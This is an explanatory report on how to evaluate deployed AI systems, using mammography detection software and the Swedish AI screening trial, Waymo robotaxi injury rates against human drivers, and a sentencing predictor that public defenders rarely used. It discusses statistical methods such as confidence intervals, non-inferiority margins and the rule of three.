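| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Share of cancers detected (sensitivity) | 80.4% | 84.0% |

The increases in recalls and biopsies were too large to be due to chance, but the changes in the last two rows could have been. Only 156 of the women screened with the software had cancer, so the confidence interval for the final 84.0% runs from 77% to 89%. That range includes the 88% in the FDA's notice, so the study could not rule out the benefit the manufacturer had found. It did show that any benefit came with many more false alarms.

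Estimates of the harm from false alarms vary widely. Fenton's team calculated that the software caused about 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer found. Health Imaging reports that in 2010 the radiology researcher Karla Kerlikowske combined several studies and estimated 50 extra diagnoses, 1,190 false alarms and 80 biopsies of healthy women for every 100,000 women screened, or about 24 false alarms per extra cancer. The difference matters because a woman might reasonably accept 24 false alarms per extra cancer but not 157.

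Some of the extra cancers may not have been worth finding. After the seven clinics adopted the software, the share of detected cancers that were ductal carcinoma in situ rose from 28% to 37%. These abnormal cells are confined to the milk ducts and often neither grow nor spread. Fenton told Reuters, as quoted by AJMC, that the software might be leading to a lot of unnecessary surgery and radiation in older women. A clinic that counted only detected cancers would record such cases as successes.

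Lehman and colleagues answered two possible objections to the 2007 study, that radiologists were still learning to use the software in its first years and that most mammograms were then on film. They analysed 625,625 digital mammograms from 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009. A total of 271 radiologists had read 495,818 of these with the software and 129,807 without it. The study followed each woman for a year, or until her next screening if that came sooner.

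| | With the software | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of cancers detected (sensitivity) | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ detected per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Cancers diagnosed after a clear mammogram, per 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

Only the difference in ductal carcinoma in situ was larger than chance would easily explain. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results.

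The extra recalls seen in the 2007 study had disappeared. With the software, 8.7% of mammograms led to a recall, compared with 9.1% without it. Perhaps radiologists had learned to dismiss most of the software's marks, which would remove both its harm and its benefit. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reading experiment in which the marks did not affect radiologists' decisions.

More worryingly, the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software had a sensitivity of 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. The software may have made them less watchful, since another experiment found that radiologists were more likely to overlook a visible tumour if the program had not marked it. But clinics may also have used the software on more difficult cases, and Lehman and colleagues advise caution because the result comes from a subgroup. Neither large study assigned the software at random,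 so unmeasured differences between clinics or patients could have affected the results of both. Even so, the studies make it hard to believe that American women were benefiting greatly from the software, which cost the country more than $400 million a year.

Clinics kept using computer-aided detection anyway. *Utilization of Computer-Aided Detection for Digital Screening Mammography in the United States* (2017) surveyed random samples of clinics to test whether use had declined as the evidence accumulated. Among clinics with digital equipment, 91.4% used the software in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016.

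### Why laboratory tests had looked better

According to Lehman and colleagues, the early favourable studies mostly tested whether the program could mark known cancers on selected mammograms. Such a test includes a much higher share of cancers than a clinic sees, so it understates how many false alarms there would be in practice for each cancer found.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports a test of this kind, in which 19 radiologists read mammograms from 120 women. The mammograms had originally been declared clear, but 31 of the women later turned out to have cancer. With the software, the radiologists recognised 42.1% of the cancers, up from 32.2% without it, and wrongly recalled 23.9% of the other women, up from 16.9%. Across all 19 radiologists' readings, they recognised 58 more cancers and raised 118 more false alarms, or about two for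 each extra cancer recognised.

Real screening finds perhaps five cancers among 1,000 women. If the software changed both percentages by the same amount there, it would catch one more cancer among 2,000 women and cause about 140 more false alarms. This is only a rough calculation, because the cancers in the test were unusually hard to see, but it shows how a result that looks good in a laboratory can be consistent with the poor one from Fenton's seven clinics.

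The other problem was that a mark helps only if the radiologist acts on it, so the program's ability to mark tumours was a poor guide to how well a radiologist would do with it. In the same test, the program marked the mammograms of 73 of the 89 women without cancer. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even on the most optimistic assumption, one extra cancer found per 1,000 women, a radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it. Radiologists in a test know that many of the cases are cancers and may study every mark, but in a clinic, where almost every mark is false, they are likely to develop alert fatigue.

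### Cancers found between screenings

A better outcome measure is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear mammogram and the next scheduled screening. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) explains that these tumours either went unnoticed at screening or developed afterwards and are more aggressive. Their number is the closest thing screening has to a count of undetected errors, because a woman's later illness can reveal a mistake the radiologist didn't notice.

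The number of interval cancers also helps show whether a system is finding more than harmless tumours. A system that finds more ductal carcinoma in situ will raise the number of cancers detected even if it helps nobody. Finding tumours that would never have grown will not reduce the number of interval cancers, because those tumours would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. If interval cancers do fall, the system must be finding some tumours that would soon have caused symptoms.

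*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) gives the final results of the first randomised trial to compare interval cancers with and without modern AI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is normal in Sweden. In the other group, an AI system was used to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and to help them spot suspicious areas.

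The trial's earlier analyses had already reported detection rates and workload, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises. Together the main results are:

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
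| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AI support also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial does not show that AI reduces them.

The gain in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, is less reassuring than it looks, because sensitivity here is the number of cancers detected at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Finding more cancers raises it even if interval cancers stay the same. If the AI group had kept its 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women but had the control group's 1.76 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%, more than two thirds of the way to 80.5%. If the figures are taken at face value, AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women and prevented only 0.2 interval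 cancers. Later screenings would have found some of the remaining 1.2, and others might never have caused harm.

Some evidence suggests that many of the extra cancers mattered. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers, which have spread into surrounding tissue, but not for cancers in situ. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that most of the additional tumours were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers larger than two centimetres (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), although Gommers and colleagues present these counts only descriptively. Much longer follow-up is needed to find out whether fewer women will die.

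The trial does not show how modern AI compares with the old software. In Sweden, AI did part of a second radiologist's work, whereas American clinics usually had a single radiologist using the software. Swedish radiologists also recall about 2% of women, compared with around 9% in the study by Lehman and colleagues. An American clinic that bought the same AI could therefore get quite different results.

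### How much worse a system may be

Interval cancers are so rare that showing a modest improvement takes a very large trial. The Swedish rates imply about 82 cases in the AI group and 93 in the control group. If AI does reduce interval cancers by 12%, a trial would need roughly 580,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as in Sweden, to have an 80% chance of showing it.

The Swedish researchers therefore set out to answer an easier question, whether AI is at most slightly worse, using a non-inferiority trial. In such a trial, researchers choose a margin, the largest loss they would accept, before seeing the results so that they can't pick one that suits the data. The new system passes only if the confidence interval excludes any loss as large as the margin.

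The margin in Sweden was 20%. The interval cancer rate with AI, divided by the rate without it, had to be below 1.20 even at the upper end of the confidence interval. The result was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI passed narrowly. The other rows in this table are invented, to show what different results would have meant:

| Ratio of interval cancer rates | Confidence interval | Conclusion with a 20% margin |
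| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.88 (the actual result) | 0.65 to 1.18 | Not unacceptably worse, but not shown to be better |
| 0.88, in a trial half the size | 0.58 to 1.34 | Unclear, because a loss above 20% is still possible |
| 0.80 | 0.68 to 0.94 | Better |
| 1.10 | 1.02 to 1.19 | Worse, but within the margin |

As the last row shows, a system can be called "non-inferior" even when it is demonstrably worse than what it replaces, so readers should check the margin before relying on the term.

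A margin is an error tolerance, and choosing it is a value judgment. At the control group's rate, a 20% margin allows about 35 additional interval cancers for every 100,000 women screened. The same data would not have met a 15% margin. The screening programme saves a great deal of radiologists' time, while the women bear the harm if the AI turns out to be worse. They may also benefit from the saving. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that screening programmes are short of radiologists, and a shortage may make women wait. But the women being screened have a good claim to be asked how many missed cancers that saving is worth.

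### Whether trials are too slow

The Swedish trial took almost five years from the first participant to the final results, and AI developers release new versions much faster. By the time a trial's results are published, the version it tested may no longer be in use. The radiologist Ferris Hall, quoted in MDedge, said it took two or three decades of controversy to prove that mammography screening itself saves lives.

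Waiting can also cause harm. In a country that screens a million women a year, the best estimate from Sweden implies about 210 avoidable interval cancers for each year that AI is delayed. But the confidence interval ranges from about 620 fewer interval cancers a year with AI to about 320 more, so rushing could do as much harm as waiting.

The history of the American software is a strong argument against skipping the trial. A five-year trial that began when Medicare started paying in 2001 would have reported in 2006, before most of the later spending. Instead, the study by Lehman and colleagues came 17 years after approval, and even that could not settle whether the software made radiologists worse. Medicare also had options other than paying every clinic at once or paying none, because there are several ways to get evidence sooner.

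Researchers can report early measures while they wait for the main outcome. In August 2023, the Swedish team published a safety analysis, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023). According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the analysis covered the first 80,033 women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, with false alarms at 1.5% in both groups. That was enough to show that detection had not collapsed. Another trial, *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, has a main outcome that takes 27 months to measure, but its protocol specified which results the researchers would publish earlier. The trial also offered places only to women who had a clear mammogram but whose AI risk score was in the top 6.9%. Cancers are more common in such a group,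 so researchers can learn more from each participant.

A second approach is to have radiologists and AI read the same mammograms. Each woman serves as her own comparison, and detection results are available as soon as doctors have followed up the suspicious cases. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a trial of this type in which one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from no change to 9% more. But doctors investigate any woman flagged by either reading, so the design cannot show how many interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) would have occurred under each method alone.

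For a health system that has already decided to introduce a tool, the most practical design is often a staged rollout in random order, which is how the trial of the simpler sepsis alert worked. Imagine a region with 20 clinics, each of which screens 3,000 women every three months. Nobody uses AI in the first three months, and then five clinics, drawn by lot, start every quarter:

| Quarter | Clinics with AI | Clinics still without it |
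| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 |

After 15 months every clinic has AI, and the region has 150,000 mammograms read with it and 150,000 read without it. Comparing clinics in the same quarter separates the effect of AI from changes that affect everyone, such as better X-ray machines. If false alarms jump after the second quarter, the region can stop before the other 15 clinics switch. Interval cancers still take two years to appear, but the region can count them while the clinics keep working, as long as it records whether radiologists used AI to read each mammogram.

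The design has weaknesses. Patients and staff within one clinic resemble each other, so 300,000 mammograms from 20 clinics provide less information than 300,000 from women assigned individually. A software update in the middle of the rollout would also make the result harder to interpret, unless the developer postponed it or the clinics recorded which version they had used. The comparison also has to start before everyone has the tool, as METR's second trial showed. By 2008, nine in ten digital clinics already had the old software.

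Updates need a quicker check than a full trial. A screening programme can keep the mammograms from its trial, including those of women who later had interval cancers, and run each new version on them within days. If the new version misses tumours that the previous version found, the programme should not install it. Passing this test is weaker evidence, because the old software also did well on stored mammograms. The programme should therefore introduce the new version at a few randomly chosen clinics first and compare their recalls and detected cancers with those at the other clinics.

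Insurers could make such rollouts much easier to organise. At first, Medicare could have paid its extra $15 only to clinics that agreed to start using the software on a date chosen by lottery.

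## Driverless taxis: counting injuries per mile against human drivers

People usually learn of a road injury the same day, whereas a missed cancer can take two years to appear. Regulators can therefore judge driverless taxis by the harm they do while the cars are still in service. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, which is a measure of demand. On safety, the company claims that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles to June 2026.

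A passenger who rides 50 miles a week would expect to be in an injury crash about once in 570 years at the rate Waymo reports, and about once in 100 years at the human rate. Crashes are too rare at either rate for passengers to notice the difference, so star ratings cannot show whether the car is safer than a human driver.

### How Waymo builds the human baseline

Waymo publishes its crash figures online. They cover 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. To estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, the company starts with police records and official mileage estimates, then adjusts for several differences:

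| Difference | Adjustment |
| --- | --- |
| Waymo's figures cover only certain cities and ordinary streets | Use human crashes from the same counties, in passenger vehicles, and leave out freeways |
| Waymo often drives in dense districts, where crashes are more common | Give each district's human crash rate more weight the more Waymo drives there |
| People do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police | Raise the human injury rate to include them |
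| An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles | Count vehicles in crashes, not crashes |

Counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes makes the rates for human drivers and driverless taxis comparable. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A driverless taxi that also crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as those drivers, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with one crash in 200 miles.

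A crash counts if it injures anyone, inside or outside the Waymo, whoever was at fault. Fault is often hard to assign. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a teenager who opened the door of a Waymo travelling at 35 miles per hour. The car braked hard but ran over the teenager's foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. The count also includes crashes in which a Waymo brakes unexpectedly and is hit from behind, even though the other driver would normally be blamed. Front-to-rear collisions make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, and its advantage over human drivers is smaller in these (48%) than in most other kinds of crash.

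Waymo's published rates and percentages imply roughly these totals:

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 180 | 1,020 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 440 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |

With about 180 injury crashes, chance could shift the first percentage only within a range of about 79% to 85%. The human baseline matters more. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink to 74%. Some correction is fair, because companies must report every crash with an alleged injury, while human drivers often don't report theirs. But the 32% figure is a national estimate that may not fit each city. The airbag figures use no such correction and still show an 82% difference, so the correction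 probably doesn't explain most of Waymo's advantage.

### What outsiders have checked

Waymo's own staff did this analysis. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published in a scientific journal, describes the method, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. But Waymo supplies the mileage and writes the crash reports, so repeating the calculation would not reveal an error in either.

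Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund, read federal crash reports on driverless cars from July 2021 to December 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22% qualified, because companies had to report even trivial bumps. The researchers therefore lowered the count for driverless cars, whereas Waymo had raised the human count to include unreported crashes.

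| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Difference | −82% | −81% |
| Difference in San Francisco | −90% | −76% |

The analyses have very different human rates, but each treats driverless cars and human drivers alike, so their overall percentages almost match. The choice of baseline can still matter, as it does in San Francisco. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, while the IIHS baseline includes Oakland and other surrounding areas. For all crashes, with or without injuries, IIHS found a difference of only 35% in San Francisco, compared with 68% across the four cities it studied.

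Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective. The researchers counted 64 crashes by driverless Waymos, including 39 doubtful ones, and rejected 308 others. Without the doubtful cases, Waymo's crash rate would have been 88% below the human rate instead of 68%. The two rates would have been equal only if about 139 of the rejected crashes had also counted, so a few misjudgments would not change the conclusion.

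The study is not fully independent, because it used Waymo's mileage and two of its three authors had earlier written a checklist for such research with Waymo staff. But the study makes it much less likely that the result depends on how Waymo chose to count crashes. Nobody can run a similar study on Waymo's competitors, because they publish little or no mileage and no national rule requires them to report it.

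Teoh and colleagues also found that 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty, so there were fewer people who could be injured. If we count crashes with unknown injuries as injury crashes, 6 of the 31 empty cars and 15 of the 33 occupied cars were in injury crashes. If the empty cars' crashes had injured people as often as the occupied cars' crashes did, Waymo would have had 29 injury crashes instead of 21, and its advantage on this measure would have been 66% instead of 75%. So some of the benefit, but not most of it, comes from the cars being empty.

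### Sober drivers, newer cars and the bus

The average human driver is a low standard because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or reckless. It is the right baseline for estimating what happens when driverless taxis replace ordinary traffic, but comparing the taxis with it does not show whether they drive as well as a careful person could. Waymo says a comparison with sober drivers is difficult because nobody records how many miles sober drivers drive.

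The age of the car is easier to account for. Waymo cites insurance research covering 25 million miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims for its cars than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models. The newness of Waymo's cars therefore seems to explain little of the difference.

A regulator could also set an error tolerance much stricter than the human baseline. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that driverless taxis need to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. One order of magnitude would mean 90% fewer crashes. Waymo meets that standard for serious injuries but not for injuries overall.

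Trips by riders who would otherwise have taken the bus or stayed at home need a different baseline, because they put an extra car on the road. At Waymo's published rates, the service reduces the number of injury crashes only if more than about 18% (0.67 divided by 3.77) of its miles, including those driven empty between passengers, replace human driving. The true share is probably well above that, but a count of half a million rides a week doesn't show whether riders gave up driving or the bus. A survey asking them how they would otherwise have travelled would help to separate the two.

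### Why deaths take longer to measure

Deaths are so rare that a fleet could drive a long way without one even if it were no safer than human drivers. Suppose that the true rate is r deaths per mile and that deaths occur independently. The chance of no deaths in n miles is then e^(−rn). The highest rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of such a record is the one where

e^(−rn) = 0.05

which gives rn ≈ 3, or r ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three: after n miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n.

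In recent years, about 1.26 people have died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.26, times 100 million) to show that its rate was no worse. For injury crashes, 800,000 miles without one would be enough, using Waymo's figure of 3.77 per million miles for human drivers. Researchers can therefore draw conclusions about injuries after roughly 1/300 as many miles.

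The IIHS study found no deaths in Waymo's 50 million miles, so the upper limit on its death rate is 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. Waymo's record was therefore consistent with its being almost three times as likely as a human driver to be in a fatal crash. To show a rate below the human one, a fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. That is less than the 240 million needed using the national figure, because the IIHS figure covers only city streets and counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, while the national figure counts people killed on all roads.

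Driverless taxis with half the national death rate could easily fail this test, because they would still have a 78% chance of at least one death in 240 million miles. A single death would raise the distance needed to about 380 million miles. A regulator that insisted on no deaths would probably reject these taxis, even though they would halve the number of deaths.

Waymo has driven more than 240 million miles, but it reports deaths only together with serious injuries because it considers its mileage too low for a separate comparison. It had three crashes in the combined category, so at most three were fatal, compared with about six expected at the IIHS human rate. Chance could explain the difference. The count may also be incomplete, since Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the police report in time. The fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, at least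 on the streets where Waymo measured it.

### What the crash rate missed on freeways

Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison because, it says, it has too few miles there. It began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025 and has halted them twice since. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes the first halt, in May 2026, which accompanied a recall over how the cars detected construction zones. The recall report listed more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones. Waymo made changes and gradually resumed freeway trips from late July.

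On 5 November three Waymos drove into a closed section of US Route 101. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company then paused its driverless freeway rides in other states too. It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

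Waymo said the November incidents involved no collisions or injuries, so they would have added nothing to its injury rate, even if that rate had covered freeways. But driving into a work zone still risks injury, because people may be on foot there and cars may be moving fast. Even if 15 such entries had all ended without an injury, by the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 20% per entry.

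Some safety officials worry about regulators reacting to single events. When the IIHS study came out in July, Smart Cities Dive quoted Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, as saying that data from millions of miles should count for more than one viral video. His argument is good for city streets, where the data exist, but much weaker for freeways, where nobody has published a comparable figure. California was also responding to repeated entries that an earlier fix had failed to stop.

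If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways overall, the ban puts some passengers at higher risk because they now drive themselves. California limited this risk by letting the service continue on ordinary streets. Before the cars can return to freeways, Waymo has to show that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, which is in effect a blocking test.

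### Measures that come before harm

Work-zone entries give early warning because they happen more often than injuries and can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. Near misses can also give early warning, and a company could count, for example, the moments when two vehicles would have collided within 1.5 seconds if neither had braked or turned. It could also count red lights run, emergency vehicles blocked and times when a car stopped where it should not have.

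These counts are especially useful after a software update. Reimer warned that Waymo's cars keep changing, so miles driven several years ago may be of little use for judging the current version. Waymo combines versions because splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each group. Over 5 million miles, a version as safe as the average so far would have three or four injury crashes and one twice as dangerous would have about seven, a difference that chance could easily hide.

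An early-warning measure can give an answer sooner if the company counts opportunities for error as well as errors. Suppose a fleet encounters 10,000 road closures and wrongly enters 12 of them, a rate of 0.12%. After an update, it would have to encounter 2,500 closures without entering any to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen (3 divided by 2,500 is 0.12%). Entries per mile would be less informative because that rate would also fall if there were less roadwork.

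California has made one such measure, traffic citations, easier to collect. Under rules it adopted in 2026, police can cite driverless-car companies for moving violations, Sierra Daily News reports. Citations come from outside the company, which is an advantage over near misses that the company defines and counts itself. But the number of citations also depends on where police patrol and how closely they watch driverless cars. A city could compare that number with the violations that fixed cameras record for all vehicles.

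Fewer near misses do not guarantee fewer injuries. A company could reduce near misses by making its cars stop more often, which might cause more rear-end crashes. Researchers should therefore check whether the districts or software versions with more near misses later have more injury crashes. Until they have, a rise in near misses is a good reason to investigate, but a fall is weak evidence that the cars have become safer.

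### Why compliance reports are not enough

California's best-known early-warning data were its disengagement reports, which recorded how often a test car's automated system gave up control or a human took over. People often used them to rank companies, although the state had not designed them for this. In September 2026, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argued that neither disengagement reports nor crash reports can by themselves support a claim that one system is safer than another. They describe four kinds of mismatch, which these invented cases illustrate:

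| Mismatch | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The recorded event is not the ability people care about | A cautious company tells test drivers to take over early, so it reports more disengagements than a careless one |
| The count ignores exposure | A fleet with 100 crashes in 10 million miles looks worse than one with 20 in a million, though its crash rate is half as high |
| Conditions differ | One company tests in quiet suburbs and another in central San Francisco |
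| Companies collect data differently | One company's sensors detect light contacts that another's miss |

The federal crash reports have these problems too. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents because companies had filed duplicates and updates. In June 2025 the government raised the damage threshold for reporting, so a company's count of reported minor crashes could have fallen that month without any change in its driving.

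Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write an "evaluation contract" before using such data. It would specify the ability being judged, the outcome counted, the exposure, the conditions, how the data are generated and the comparison for the system. The contract would make it harder to claim that a result holds beyond the conditions that produced it, though it would not improve the data.

Waymo's main claim does fairly well by this standard. It is based on injury crashes per mile, compared with the rate for human drivers on similar streets in the same places. It supports a conclusion about ordinary streets in five metropolitan areas with little snow, but not about freeways, colder cities or other companies' cars. Lin and colleagues also point out that the operator usually has the most complete data and an interest in the result. Independent replication is therefore valuable, and a legal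 duty to report mileage would make it possible for every company.

### People outside the car

Waymo passengers choose to ride and can rate the trip afterwards, but pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers have to share the road with the car and are not asked for a rating. A car that drove faster past cyclists could please its passengers and raise its satisfaction score while putting the cyclists in more danger.

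Waymo's injury rate includes these people, which is one of its main strengths as a measure. The company also reports separate figures for them:

| Crashes that injured | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrians | 7 | 93 |
| Cyclists | 9 | 65 |
| Motorcyclists | 8 | 43 |

Evidence from outside Waymo is thinner for cyclists. The IIHS study found only three Waymo crashes with cyclists, with or without injuries, when human drivers would have had two or three. The confidence interval ran from 62% fewer crashes to more than three times as many, which is too wide to show whether cyclists were safer. Someone outside Waymo should repeat the analysis with the larger set of miles.

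An average can also hide a high risk to one group. Federal investigators are examining a crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. One crash does not show that the cars are more dangerous to children than human drivers are. But children are a small share of the people a car passes, so a high risk to them would barely change the overall injury rate. A deployer should report injury rates for such groups separately and set a limit for each.

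Some harm to outsiders involves no crash. A stopped car may delay an ambulance, for example, while the patient gets worse. California now requires companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* adds that officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. Response times would show whether companies comply, but to measure the harm, fire and ambulance services would also need to record the length of each delay.

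## A sentencing predictor that public defenders did not use

Researchers built a tool to help American public defenders predict criminal sentences. Its predictions were more accurate than the lawyers', but the lawyers used it so little that the researchers could not tell whether it helped anyone.

Public defenders represent people who cannot afford a lawyer. Much of their work is plea bargaining, in which a prosecutor offers a lighter charge or sentence in return for a guilty plea. To advise a client on an offer, the lawyer has to estimate what sentence the client would otherwise get.

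### A trial with too few users

The economist David Abrams found that some public defenders got much better results for their clients than others, mainly because of differences in plea bargaining. He and his colleague Megan Stevenson built a sentencing predictor to narrow the gap and looked for an office to test it. Simple Justice's *Would You Be A Tool To Validate A Tool?* (2016) reprints his recruiting email. In the email, Abrams suggests that the predictions could help lawyers, especially inexperienced ones, decide when to take a deal and when to push for a better one.

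The team later ran a pilot in the Las Vegas public defender's office. Emily Zhao, a student who worked on it, describes an algorithm that used similar past cases to predict the chance of incarceration and the length of the sentence for people accused of felonies. It took account of the offence, the defendant's criminal history and age, and the judge. The researchers planned to run the pilot for a year and randomly chose which lawyers and cases would get predictions. To see a prediction, a lawyer had to log in to a separate website.

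*Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms* (Abrams, Collopy and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that, in tests, predicted sentences more accurately than public defenders did. The lawyers had expressed strong interest beforehand, but they used it too little for the researchers to evaluate its effect on sentencing.

Random assignment could not make up for how rarely lawyers used the tool. Suppose the tool shortens a sentence by two months whenever a lawyer uses it. If lawyers with access use it in every case, their clients' sentences will be two months shorter on average than those in the comparison group. If they use it in one case in ten, the average difference falls to 0.2 months, and researchers need about 100 times as many cases to detect it, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Looking only at the cases where lawyers used the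 tool would not solve the problem, because the lawyers chose those cases.

The researchers showed that the tool was accurate, but that is not enough to conclude that a useful tool failed for lack of users. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) argues that one also has to measure how predictions change people's decisions and whether those decisions are appropriate. An accurate prediction could help a lawyer recognise a bad offer. It could also lead to a worse outcome, because the past cases include clients whose lawyers bargained badly, and a lawyer who treats the usual sentence as fair may stop negotiating too soon.

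### Why the lawyers left it alone

Abrams and colleagues draw three explanations from interviews, a prediction quiz and the trial's data. Lawyers set a high bar for new technology, partly out of habit and partly because they doubted it would help. Some distrusted the algorithm because it lacked information they had, even where its predictions were better than their intuition. The algorithm's design also raised ethical questions that could reduce trust.

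One question might be whether the predictor should include race. If judges have sentenced Black defendants more harshly, including race could make the predictions more accurate, but a lawyer who relied on them might then advise a Black client to accept a longer sentence than they would advise a white client to accept. Measuring high accuracy does not resolve a lawyer's objection to that.

Other lawyers had rejected the idea without trying it. On publicdefenders.us, a chief public defender in Harris County, Texas, explains that he turned down a very similar proposal because he thought plea decisions depended on too many subtle details, which differ between courts and cases. He also thought that an office without time to investigate its cases properly needed fewer cases, not software for bargaining over them. He did support an algorithm for bail decisions, where he would tolerate more error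 because a court can change those decisions later, whereas a conviction or sentence is permanent.

Simple Justice, a criminal defence lawyer's blog, objected to the trial itself, arguing that lawyers could not ethically test an unproven tool on their clients, and that clients could not give informed consent to the use of predictions of unknown validity. A commenter replied that lawyers would still use their own judgment and could give the prediction whatever weight it deserved. Testing the tool on closed cases deals with part of the blog's objection, because it puts no client at risk. Such a test can establish the tool's accuracy, but not its effect on lawyers' advice.

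Public defenders also have reasons for not using AI that have little to do with any one tool's quality. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed practitioners across the United States and found that costs and restrictive office norms limited adoption.

### Algorithm aversion

One possible cause of non-use is algorithm aversion, which *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) defines as the tendency to ignore a tool's recommendations after seeing that they can be wrong. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term in 2015. In their experiments, people chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example about how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had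 also seen it outperform the person.

Overruling the model lowered the participants' pay, because they were paid for accuracy and the model was more accurate than they were. In the task about students, they also had no private knowledge to justify overruling it, since they saw the same details about each student that the model used. A lawyer who has spent an hour with a client may know relevant facts that a model doesn't use.

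*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites later research showing that people rely on an algorithm less when they see it repeat the same mistake, and that giving them some control over it reduces their aversion. Relying on it less may be reasonable, since a repeated mistake is evidence of a lasting fault. People also have an opposite tendency, automation bias, to follow wrong recommendations despite evidence against them.

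Dietvorst has since proposed a broader account. *Understanding When Laypeople Adopt Predictive Algorithms* (2025) argues that people decide whether to use an algorithm mainly by how well they expect it to perform, but that people without expertise in prediction judge performance differently from experts. Laypeople care much more about the difference between a perfect forecast and a near miss than about the same difference between two bad forecasts. They therefore tend to judge an algorithm by how often it is almost exactly right, while experts usually look at its average error.

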